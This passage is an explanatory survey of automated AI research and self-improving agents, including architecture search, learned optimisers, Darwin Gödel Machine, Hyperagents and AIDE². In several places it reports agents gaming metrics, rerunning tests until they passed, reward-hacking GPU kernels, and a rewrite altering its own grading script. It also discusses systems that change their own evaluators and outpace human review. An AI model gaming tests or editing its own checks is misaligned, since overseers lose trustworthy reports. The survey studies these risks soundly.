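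Google researchers Barret Zoph and Quoc Le started the modern work on this problem in 2016. Their search strategy was a neural network, called the controller, which described a new network one setting at a time. The program trained each new network and used its accuracy as the controller's reward, so the controller became more likely to produce designs similar to the accurate ones. The search found an image classifier that rivalled the best human designs, but used 800 GPUs for about four weeks.

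In 2018, ENAS cut the computation required roughly a thousandfold through weight sharing. It trains one large network that contains all the candidates as parts, and each candidate uses that network's weights instead of being trained from scratch. DARTS, from the same year, uses no controller. At each position in the network, it blends all the possible operations, say 50 per cent of one, 30 per cent of another and 20 per cent of a third. Gradient descent adjusts these proportions along with the weights, and at the end DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares.

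### The random-search comparison

A simple way to test a search strategy is to replace it with random choice and leave everything else alone. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, did this on two standard benchmarks, one for language and one for small images. Random search that stopped training unpromising networks early did at least as well as ENAS on both. Random search with weight sharing got the best published architecture-search result on the language benchmark. Another group reported in the same month that several leading methods did no better on average than random picks from the same search space.

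These results are not very surprising, because people had already put much of their knowledge into the search spaces. If the accuracies of the networks in a space are spread evenly between 96 and 97.5 per cent, and the best older design reaches 95, the best of 20 random picks will average about 97.43 per cent. A perfect search strategy would reach 97.5. Its inventors could report a gain of 2.5 points over the older design, although the strategy added only about 0.07 points over random search.

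If only one network in a million in a search space worked, 20 random picks would almost certainly fail, and a good heuristic would help a great deal. Comparing a heuristic with random search therefore shows how much of the result comes from the heuristic and how much from the people who designed the space. Li and Talwalkar also found that many published results were hard to reproduce, so they released their code and random seeds and reported several runs.

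### Optimisers that are neural networks

An optimiser is also a search heuristic, since it decides which set of weights to try next. The simplest one, gradient descent, uses the rule

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how fast the error rises as the weight increases. If the error is the square of the weight and the weight is 2, the gradient is 4. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.6, closer to the best value of 0. A learning rate of 1 moves it to −2, and the next step moves it back to 2, so it never improves. With a larger rate still, the weight diverges, growing without limit. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adapts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients, but people still have to choose its learning rate.

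A learned optimiser replaces the hand-designed update formula with a small neural network that takes gradients and similar signals as input and outputs the change to each weight. An outer level of training finds this network's own weights. It scores each candidate optimiser by using it to train many other networks, so each test takes a lot of compute.

Early learned optimisers were brittle and did badly on unfamiliar problems. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) addressed this with more computing power and a much larger variety of training tasks. In a final test, a finished learned optimiser trained new ones from scratch, which the paper compares to a compiler compiling itself. The comparison is imperfect, because a compiler that recompiles itself soon reaches a fixed point. But the result of training depends on how well the optimiser works, so further rounds could keep bringing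 gains.

### Learned optimisers that trained themselves

In the 2020 work, a hand-designed optimiser had still trained the first learned one. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed that step. Their method, a form of population-based training, went as follows:

1. They created ten learned optimisers with random weights.
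2. Each optimiser trained on a wide range of tasks, including language modelling and image classification. Another optimiser, chosen at random from the same ten, computed the changes to its weights.
3. About every three hours, the system compared two randomly chosen optimisers on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one, together with that optimiser's choice of trainer.
4. Half the time it then switched to a different random trainer. One time in ten it also changed how many steps of a task to run before computing an update.

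The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimisers diverged or learned slowly, as one would expect when one random network trains another. The periodic comparisons presumably got the process started by discarding weights that a bad trainer had damaged. After some days the optimisers matched Adam when Adam used one learning rate for all tasks. Training then sped up, and the final optimisers beat Adam even when Metz and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately for each task.

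People still designed the structure of the optimiser's network, the tasks, the score and the population method. Metz and colleagues say they used no hand-designed optimiser "in any part of the process", which is true of the rule that changed the weights. But a person also wrote the procedure that picked the better of two candidates every three hours, which is itself a form of search.

Of the cases so far, this one has the most direct route to compounding, because the program being improved also does the improving. The acceleration in the training curves is consistent with compounding, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve can also steepen when learning gets past a difficult early stage, whichever optimiser does the training. Metz and colleagues do not report a run in which Adam trained the same population for the same ten days, or an equal-budget comparison of early and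 late optimisers as trainers. The final comparison with Adam also used the kinds of task on which the optimisers had trained, so it was not a held-out test.

### VeLO and a learned rule for reinforcement learning

Metz and other Google researchers followed this in 2022 with VeLO, a learned optimiser that took about 4,000 TPU-months to train. They presented it as a replacement for Adam that needed no tuning, and it trained most of their test problems faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. They also warned that it did worse on models and training runs much larger than those it was trained on. A year later, Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on an independent benchmark and found that one of its settings needed tuning, and that it neither trained faster nor reached better solutions than its competitors. Hand-designed optimisers remain in wide use, including in the training script that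 Karpathy gave to his agents in 2026.

The results of a related project have held up better so far. In October 2025, a Google DeepMind team published a learned rule in *Nature* for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The system ran a population of agents in many environments while a separate network learned what targets to set for their updates. The resulting rule beat existing rules on a standard set of Atari games and several strong methods on benchmarks not used in its discovery. But a conventional, hand-designed method trained the network that produced the rule, so, unlike Metz's optimisers, the rule did not improve the system that discovered it.

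### ASI-Arch

Language models have since removed the need for a fixed list of layers and connections to search over, because they can write any architecture as code. ASI-Arch applied this to linear attention. A standard language model compares each word with all earlier words, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention carries a compact summary forward instead, so computation grows only in proportion to the length.

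*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. One agent modifies a high-scoring earlier design, a second trains the result and repairs errors, and a third writes up the lessons for the next round. The score gives equal weight to training loss, benchmark results and a language model's rating of the design.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved what they call state-of-the-art results. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The next table shows average accuracy at the largest size.

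| Architecture | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the last column of the table, where their best design gains 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times Mamba2's gain. The design gains 1.52 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the six new ones, where one of the five finalists did slightly worse than DeltaNet. Such comparisons also seem noisy. Gated DeltaNet, a later, human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, scores 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet overall, mostly because of a single benchmark.

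The five new designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory. All the models were trained on the same amount of text. With equal training time, DeltaNet would have processed at least a fifth more text than any of the five.

The first version of the paper made much larger claims. Its title announced an "AlphaGo moment", after the program that beat the world's best Go players. The abstract called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research, and claimed the first scaling law for scientific discovery. Critics replied that the small differences could be random variation, that a persuasive description could sway the language-model judge, and that one straight line on a graph does not establish a law. The current version has a new title, and its abstract omits the claims about superintelligence and a scaling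 law.

The straight line plots the number of successful designs against the number of experiments. A system that succeeded at a constant rate, without ever improving, would produce the same line. If ASI-Arch had become better at finding designs, the line should have curved upward.

There is better evidence that the designs contain some useful ideas. Xu and colleagues had the system distil rules from its best designs and apply them to three other kinds of network at 340 million parameters. The selected variants gained 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points over their baselines.

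### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a much simpler loop (Karpathy, 2026). It gives a coding agent one file that contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop. The agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if it lowers validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text. The agent can run about 100 experiments a night.

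In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Fortune (2026) reports that the same 20 changes cut the training time of a larger, though still small, model by 11 per cent. This is evidence that their benefit was not limited to a tiny model in a five-minute run.

It does not show whether the task needed a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the agent with conventional tuning programs, which adjust numerical settings and cannot write code. The researchers extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's file, such as the number of layers and the learning rates, and chose a range for each. Every method had 24 hours of GPU time and three separate runs.

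| Method | Bits per byte, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Starting configuration | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B agent, limited to the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B agent, editing the code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent, editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a conventional tuning program | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE estimates which settings are common among good runs and rare among bad ones. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the Opus agent falls short of TPE, but the difference is a tenth or less of the variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. Even a tie is a modest result for an agent that could change anything in the file. The search strategy did matter this time, since random search did poorly, partly because 56 per cent of its trials ran out of memory.

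The team's own method, Centaur, performed best by combining both approaches. A conventional program proposes every trial, and on 30 per cent of trials it also passes its internal estimates to a language model, which can override the proposal. The ranking may be different with the stronger models released since these tests.

### Recursive and the training speedruns

In June 2026, the company Recursive published *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which reports results from a larger automated research system on the same five-minute task that Karpathy used. The baseline was the best solution from autoresearch@home, a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had worked on the task. After removing some minor reward hacks from that solution, Recursive measured it at 0.9372 bits per byte over ten random seeds. Recursive's own system reached 0.9109. These scores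 are not comparable with those of Ferreira and colleagues, because Recursive used a faster chip, which fits more training into five minutes.

Recursive also started its system from a plain, untuned model, and the system improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public solution. The company acknowledges that the underlying language models may already have learned many of the techniques. The gain was much smaller on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Training time fell by about 3 per cent, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, against a record that many people had already worked to improve.

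A second version of that speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds, which makes it mainly a test of optimiser design. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 language models. Each run used eight GPUs, had no internet access and began with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second with 54 per cent.

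Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, and the best ones outperformed the rest by experimenting more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that had stopped helping. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) likewise writes that early evidence suggests AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

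In a statement published with Amazon in July, Recursive (2026) announced a $410 million cloud-computing agreement, and its chief executive, Richard Socher, predicted that the company's advantage "will compound". None of the June results measures compounding, because the models that the system improved are tiny and do not drive its research. A more direct route to compounding is to let the agent revise its own research methods, as AIDE² does in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

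### AI4AI-Bench

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most compounding would have to come from better training algorithms, because every later model inherits them. Faster kernels, by contrast, eventually reach the limits of the hardware. *AI4AI-Bench* therefore tests whether agents can improve the algorithms in ten existing research projects, which range from fine-tuning a coding model to removing unneeded weights from a finished one.

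An agent has four hours on one GPU to change a project's code and can run a quick test any number of times. The benchmark then keeps only the code, runs it from scratch for up to 12 hours and measures the result with an evaluation the agent could not use. It runs and evaluates the original code in the same way. On the common scale, 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result.

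Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, meaning the agent had made the project worse or delivered nothing usable. The scale somewhat understates the agents' ability, because a score of 1 is impossible on some tasks. In language modelling, for instance, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty.

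A language model sorted the submissions by what they had changed. Of the 263 with a recognisable change, 141 changed only training settings, such as the length of training or the learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example through a new loss function or new training data. They scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group, but stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not have caused the higher scores.

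Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of these deeper changes from 8 to 64 per cent and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Some of that rise occurred because most attempts that produced no usable model came from the two lowest settings.

The largest gains came from redefining the task. In one project, the original code trains a model by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the model solves 17 per cent of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves, which raised the rate to 100 per cent. This is a sensible way to solve Sokoban, but it requires a program that can compute the best move, so it would not help with problems that nobody can yet solve. Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents "recover a competent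 default rather than design past one".

### What correctness means without a certificate

A checker can verify whether a SAT solver's answer is correct, but the claim that one architecture or optimiser is better than another is statistical. It can hold for one dataset, model size or training time and fail for another, and no certificate can prove in advance that it will hold.

One kind of error has a definite test. A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, but a faulty architecture may let it see the word it is supposed to predict. Such a model gets an excellent score but is useless for writing text. ASI-Arch rejected any design whose loss fell suspiciously far below the baseline's. At the second stage, it also changed later words in a text and checked that the model's internal values for earlier words stayed the same.

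Overfitting is harder to detect because the measured gain is real on the data that produced it. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes an optimiser that learned to reduce the error on training examples. It did so faster than existing methods, but the networks it trained did poorly on new examples. When the researchers instead rewarded a low error on validation examples, the learned optimiser beat existing methods on new examples too.

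The same thing can happen to an agent that tries hundreds of changes against one validation set, since some will score better by luck. To prevent this, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average of eight training runs beat the target by a set margin. A recipe that only matched the target would pass this test about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect added the rule after agents in earlier experiments had adjusted the number of runs until they passed.

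Comparing a new design with a baseline can mislead even when both measurements are accurate, because the new design may have had more tuning, time or memory. AI4AI-Bench gives the old and new code the same hardware and time limit, which removes part of the problem but doesn't correct for an original algorithm that was never tuned carefully.

Gains can also vanish at larger scale. About 45 of the 150 ASI-Arch designs that reached the second stage failed to match the state of the art there, although all had beaten DeltaNet as small models. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from its speedrun would scale. Karpathy's 11 per cent saving carried over to a larger model, but that model was still small. A developer can confirm such a gain at full size only by paying for a full-size training run, an expense that searching on small models was meant to avoid.

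## Agents that rewrite their own search procedure

Karpathy's autoresearch agent edits a training script while its own code stays fixed. The systems below edit the agent's code, which controls what to try next, what to remember and when to abandon an idea. That code is a search heuristic for finding improvements, so a better version could make the next round more productive.

### The Gödel machine

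In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest design of this kind, the Gödel machine. It pursues a stated goal while part of it searches for proofs about the machine's own code. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, adds that the theory accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, since the machine could have spent it on its goal.

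Such a proof is much harder than the ones in earlier sections. Alive2 can prove only that an optimised function still behaves as it should, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove that a change will be beneficial in the long run. Suppose a coding agent considers adding "run the tests before you finish" to its instructions. Whether this helps depends on how a language model with billions of weights responds and on which bugs the agent will meet. Nobody knows how to write axioms that could be used to prove that the change will help.

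Later researchers therefore kept the self-editing and replaced the proof with a test. The system makes the change, runs the new version on sample tasks and checks the score. Testing makes the idea practical but removes the guarantee, because a harmful change can pass by luck or by exploiting the test.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program called the seed improver, which uses a language model to improve other programs. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, explain that STOP applies this improver to its own code and chooses successors by how well they improve other programs. The language model stays fixed. Zelikman's team compared the seed with the self-improved version on the same tasks, with the same starting solution and equal budgets. This is the right way to test whether the improver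 got better, and Chen and colleagues classify the result as mixed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a whole coding agent. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent studies its own test results and edits its own code to produce a child. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The useful changes included a more precise editing tool and a step that generated several candidate fixes and chose among them. The developers also reported that one agent gamed a metric instead of fixing the problem the metric was meant to detect.

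When the original agent made all the edits, the score on SWE-bench Verified reached only 39 per cent, so letting the improver change seems to have helped over the whole run. But the changing and fixed improvers were soon working on different agents, so the comparison does not show that a late improver would beat an early one from the same starting point.

### Which agent to edit next

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving its own code. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, with some strong agents producing poor descendants and some mediocre agents producing good ones.

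Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead measures the combined pass rate of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 each, while agent B passes 4 and its children pass 6 and 7. A has the better individual score, but A and its children pass 12 of 30 tests while B and its children pass 17, so the system is more likely to build on B. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score, after the researchers removed the results that would have made the comparison circular.

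Wang and colleagues also reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with cheaper models and a smaller budget. Its score rose from 40 to 53.3 per cent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 20.3 to 27.1 per cent on Polyglot. These gains were smaller than the original ones, but they came from another group using different models.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 and 30.5 per cent from the same starting agents. Its lead on the 60 tasks was only two tasks, so its saving in computing time is more convincing. It used 517 processor-hours on those tasks instead of 1,231, partly because it edits some agents while testing others. In a longer run, its best agent solved 40.1 per cent of unseen tasks from a related benchmark, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent.

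### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing its own code. This assumption is even less plausible outside programming, since learning to write better poems does not teach an agent to edit its own code. The system also relies on a hand-written procedure, which it cannot change, to turn past results into an instruction for the next edit.

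Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the job that the benchmark measures. The meta agent reads the code and scores of earlier versions and edits the program, including the meta agent itself. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few working children.
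2. The parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program.
3. The system tries the new version on a few tasks and gives it the full set if it does well enough.
4. The new version joins the archive with its scores.

The language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents all stayed fixed in the main experiments.

Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately simple program and ran each method five times. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median score on unseen papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing reviewing agent. In another task, the agent wrote reward functions for training a simulated robot, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original meta agent made every edit, the final scores on the two tasks were 0.0 and 0.213.

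A Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand for the two tasks scored 0.590 and 0.348. These scores did not differ from the hyperagents' by a statistically significant amount, so the hyperagents roughly matched it without manual customisation.

The meta agents had given themselves general tools for running a search, including a tracker that compared recent scores with older ones and a memory for conclusions and plans. One meta agent noted that it should combine version 55, which judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, with version 64, which was better balanced. According to a later note, version 66 had gone wrong by accepting 94 per cent of papers.

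### Does a better meta agent transfer?

To measure the meta agent separately, Zhang and colleagues introduced improvement@k (imp@k). The meta agent can create up to k new task agents from a given starting agent. The system picks the one with the best validation score, and imp@k is that agent's test score minus the starting agent's. For example, if the starting agent scores 0.20 on the test and the chosen agent scores 0.50, imp@50 is 0.30. The meta agent stays fixed throughout, so the result reflects the skill it already has.

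Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards were tested on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With both parts transferred, imp@50 was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original hyperagent.

Chen and colleagues objected in October 2026 that this experiment had moved the task agent along with the meta agent, so the improvers did not start from the same place. The November version of *Hyperagents* includes a comparison that separates the two:

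| Part taken from earlier runs | imp@50, median of five runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The runs in the first and third rows start from the same task agent and have the same number of attempts, which answers the objection. The evolved meta agent was better at this job than the original.

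The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the starting task agent scored zero simply because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so even a correct grade earned no credit. The original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 attempts. The starting agent for paper review had the same fault, so the evolved meta agents came from runs that had already had to overcome it. Some of the 0.630 must therefore come from learning to follow the required format and the rest from better grading, but the experiment does not separate the two.

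A longer experiment tested whether improvements accumulate from one run to the next. This time the meta agents could keep changing, and each run lasted 200 rounds. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, against 0.610 for runs that began with the original one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred agents improved faster at first, but the original ones nearly caught up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains are harder to make at higher scores. That is reasonable, but it would also make any lasting advantage hard to detect. They write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

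The system also improved a strong hand-made grader. On the full grading benchmark, a transferred meta agent raised the grader's accuracy from 0.561 to 0.601.

### AIDE²: two loops and a hidden grade

AIDE², by the company Weco AI, rewrites an agent for AI research. Srikanth and colleagues published it in September 2026. Its inner loop is an agent that improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model or solves a scheduling problem. Its outer loop improves the inner agent:

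1. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one.
2. The new inner agent works on a fixed set of tasks. It sees a public score for each attempt and chooses one solution per task to submit.
3. The system scores the submitted solutions on private data that the inner agent never sees. The average over all tasks is the agent's grade.
4. If the grade beats the previous best, the next round edits the new version.

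Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers both the language model and running the code, so an agent cannot win by spending more. The private data make it harder to win by exploiting the public scores. This mattered in practice because about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best on those scores.

The starting agent was a simplified version of AIDE, an existing research agent. The outer agent was a commercial version that people at Weco had developed over two years. It did all the editing throughout the main run, working from one rewritten agent to the next without being replaced by any of them. So far, AIDE² resembles Magellan, except that it rewrites a research agent instead of a compiler rule.

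The main run took eight days and accepted seven of 99 proposals. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-built agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of real improvement. By the calculation in the first section, a loop that tests 99 worthless proposals accepts about four on average, and seven or more about one time in nine. Luck alone could also produce the counts of two and four. The case for real improvement depends on the held-out tests.

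### Results on held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the versions from steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent on four benchmarks not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research codebases. In the weather task, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. Higher scores are better on all four.

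| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | Weather task | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Both rewritten agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The final version is clearly ahead of the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, but only slightly ahead on MLE-Bench and level with it on FML-Bench, where the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty. The weather result is striking because nothing in the selection tasks resembled forecasting, though that benchmark is a single problem. Both rewritten agents found nearly the same solution to it in all three attempts, while the other two agents found a comparable one at most once each.

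Most of the gain came by step 47. The final version was better on ALE-Bench, about the same on the weather task and FML-Bench, and slightly worse on MLE-Bench.

The improvements also held with a different language model. The main run used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, for the inner agents. In a later test on ALE-Bench with larger budgets, the final agent scored 1,858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1,796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench, however, the new code made no clear difference with Fable 5.

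### The new search policy

The starting agent was greedy. It always built on the highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. If that draft couldn't lead to a good solution, the agent still used the rest of its budget refining it.

The final agent divides its drafts among five strategies, including a conservative approach, an aggressive rewrite and an ensemble of several methods. At each step it picks a strategy, mostly using a standard rule called UCB1, and builds on the best solution found under that strategy. Like the coded search policy in the CompoundingKernel experiment, UCB1 favours options that have scored well and options that have had few tries.

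On 30 per cent of steps the agent instead chooses a strategy at random, with better odds for those that have produced high scores. Every five steps it also takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy, so it can escape a dead end without losing its best work.

The final agent also manages its memory differently. The starting agent put the full history of attempts into each request to the language model, and some of its runs ended early because the request became too long for the model. The final agent sends a short summary instead, and includes up to three recurring error messages if at least 15 per cent of attempts contain bugs. By the end of a run, its requests were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter requests cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts.

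Many of these ideas are old, as are many that AIDE² rejected, such as separately evolving populations and majority votes among solutions. The outer agent mainly found which known methods suited the inner agent and its budget. Green and colleagues saw much the same in their AI-written SAT solvers.

### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also had the agents write GPU kernels to score highly on an isolated speed test, a task known to invite reward hacking. They then put each kernel into the training code of a real model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was at least slightly faster in the isolated test but crashed during training or lost more than half of its speedup.

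The rate was 55 per cent for the starting agent, 39 per cent at step 47 and 32 per cent at step 85, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. With only 38 combinations of kernel and model, the final agent's advantage over the human-built one is about three cases. The fall from 55 to 32 per cent is more substantial. As in the larger study of kernel-writing agents, the rate includes legitimate optimisations that failed to carry over.

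AIDE² never rewarded this behaviour directly, but it selected agents on hidden data, which favours those whose solutions hold up outside the visible test. The final agent also tells its language model that a private test will follow and instructs it to prefer robust solutions. The researchers did not determine which rewrite caused the fall.

In another case, the scoring script for one task gave no credit for any test case if one crashed. A rewritten agent added a patch so that the other cases still counted. Srikanth and colleagues point out that it repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But part of the rise in the grade may come from the repair. The patch also shows that a rewrite could affect how the system calculated its grade, so a less helpful rewrite could have inflated it.

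### The ignition test

None of this shows that the new agents are better at driving improvement. To test that, Srikanth and colleagues put one of them in charge of the outer loop. They call this the ignition test, after the point at which self-improvement would start to sustain itself. They argue that a new agent should take over the outer loop only if it drives improvement better than the agent that produced it.

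The agent from step 47 served as the outer agent in three runs, and the human-built agent did so in three others. All six runs started with the step-47 agent as the inner agent and lasted 50 steps. The mean final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as the outer agent and 0.782 with the human-built one.

The new agent reached its final level after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, so it may find improvements faster. But the authors call the test inconclusive because final grades varied considerably from run to run, and three runs per agent were too few to separate a small difference from chance. More runs, each followed by a full set of held-out tests, would have cost too much. The authors conclude only that the new agent was not obviously worse in the role.

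The grades may also have been too close to a limit for the test to show a difference between the groups. The main run ended at 0.778, almost exactly where both groups finished. If that is near the best grade this language model can reach on these tasks within this budget, even a much better improver would have finished with about the same grade. A starting agent that was easier to improve, or a harder set of tasks, would have left more room for a difference to appear.

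### SelfSearch

A cheaper system shows a small benefit from letting the improver change. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent edits its own code after reading records of earlier editing sessions, including its reasoning, the tools it used and what went wrong. It receives no benchmark scores during the search. For example, after struggling with long records, agents added tools for reading and filtering them.

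Yang and colleagues ran this process for ten generations, then repeated it with the original agent making every edit. They tested the resulting agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With OpenAI's models, the agents averaged 76.2 per cent when the improver changed and 74.6 per cent when it stayed fixed. With DeepSeek's models, they averaged 86.7 and 83.8 per cent. The gaps are about two and three and a half tasks, and one of the four lines of agents did slightly worse with the changing improver. Like the comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine, this one tests the benefit of letting the improver change over a whole run, but doesn't compare early and late improvers on the same job.

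A search without scores cannot exploit a score or accept a change because of a lucky test, but it also cannot reject a bad edit. One DeepSeek agent ended up solving one task fewer than the original on a multilingual benchmark. However, another search cost only $4.03 and produced an agent that solved 82 per cent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and tied with the best of nine agents in a public comparison using the same language model.

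### Lucky changes, obscure code and slow review

Srikanth and colleagues warn that noise builds up across the two loops of AIDE². The inner agent's search varies from run to run, and scoring its solution can add randomness. If a lucky score makes a worse agent the new best, every later rewrite builds on that agent. The inflated score also becomes the one to beat, so the loop may reject real improvements.

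Repeating each test reduces this risk, as does accepting only gains too large to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues found rules that allow for noise in only 17 of the 90 studies they examined. They cite one such rule, REUSE, which cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7 per cent to zero in its developers' experiments. Only 20 of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more complete runs of the loop. Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents five times. The held-out results for AIDE² all come from the main run, and no other group seems to have published a rerun of either system.

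The rewritten code can also be hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of their final agent matter and which are leftovers from earlier steps. One accepted rewrite had added a penalty meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that the penalty had never changed a choice. An engineer reading the code would probably have taken the penalty for a working safeguard. Weco also expects such complexity to make the agents harder to use in a commercial product.

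Zhang and colleagues add that self-modifying systems could eventually change faster than people can review them. Review is still manageable at today's speed. AIDE² proposed about twelve rewrites a day but accepted fewer than one, so an engineer could read every accepted change. That would become impractical if the loop ran a hundred times faster or each rewrite grew much longer. Zhang and colleagues ran their own agents in isolated environments without general internet access, and logged and published every change.

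All these systems also prevent the agent from changing some of their parts, as Lenat did with Eurisko. Hyperagents could not alter the scoring or the choice of parents in the main experiments, and SelfSearch prevents the agent from changing the code that runs and records it. These limits may also slow progress. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from a team led from the University of Cambridge, describes how improvement stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. To keep improvement going, it proposes evaluators that change along with the agents.

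An agent that can change its own test might make the test easier, so the Cambridge team's system checks each new evaluator against a fixed objective or human judgements. Chen and colleagues found 14 studies in which the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests. Eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

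## Under what conditions improvements compound

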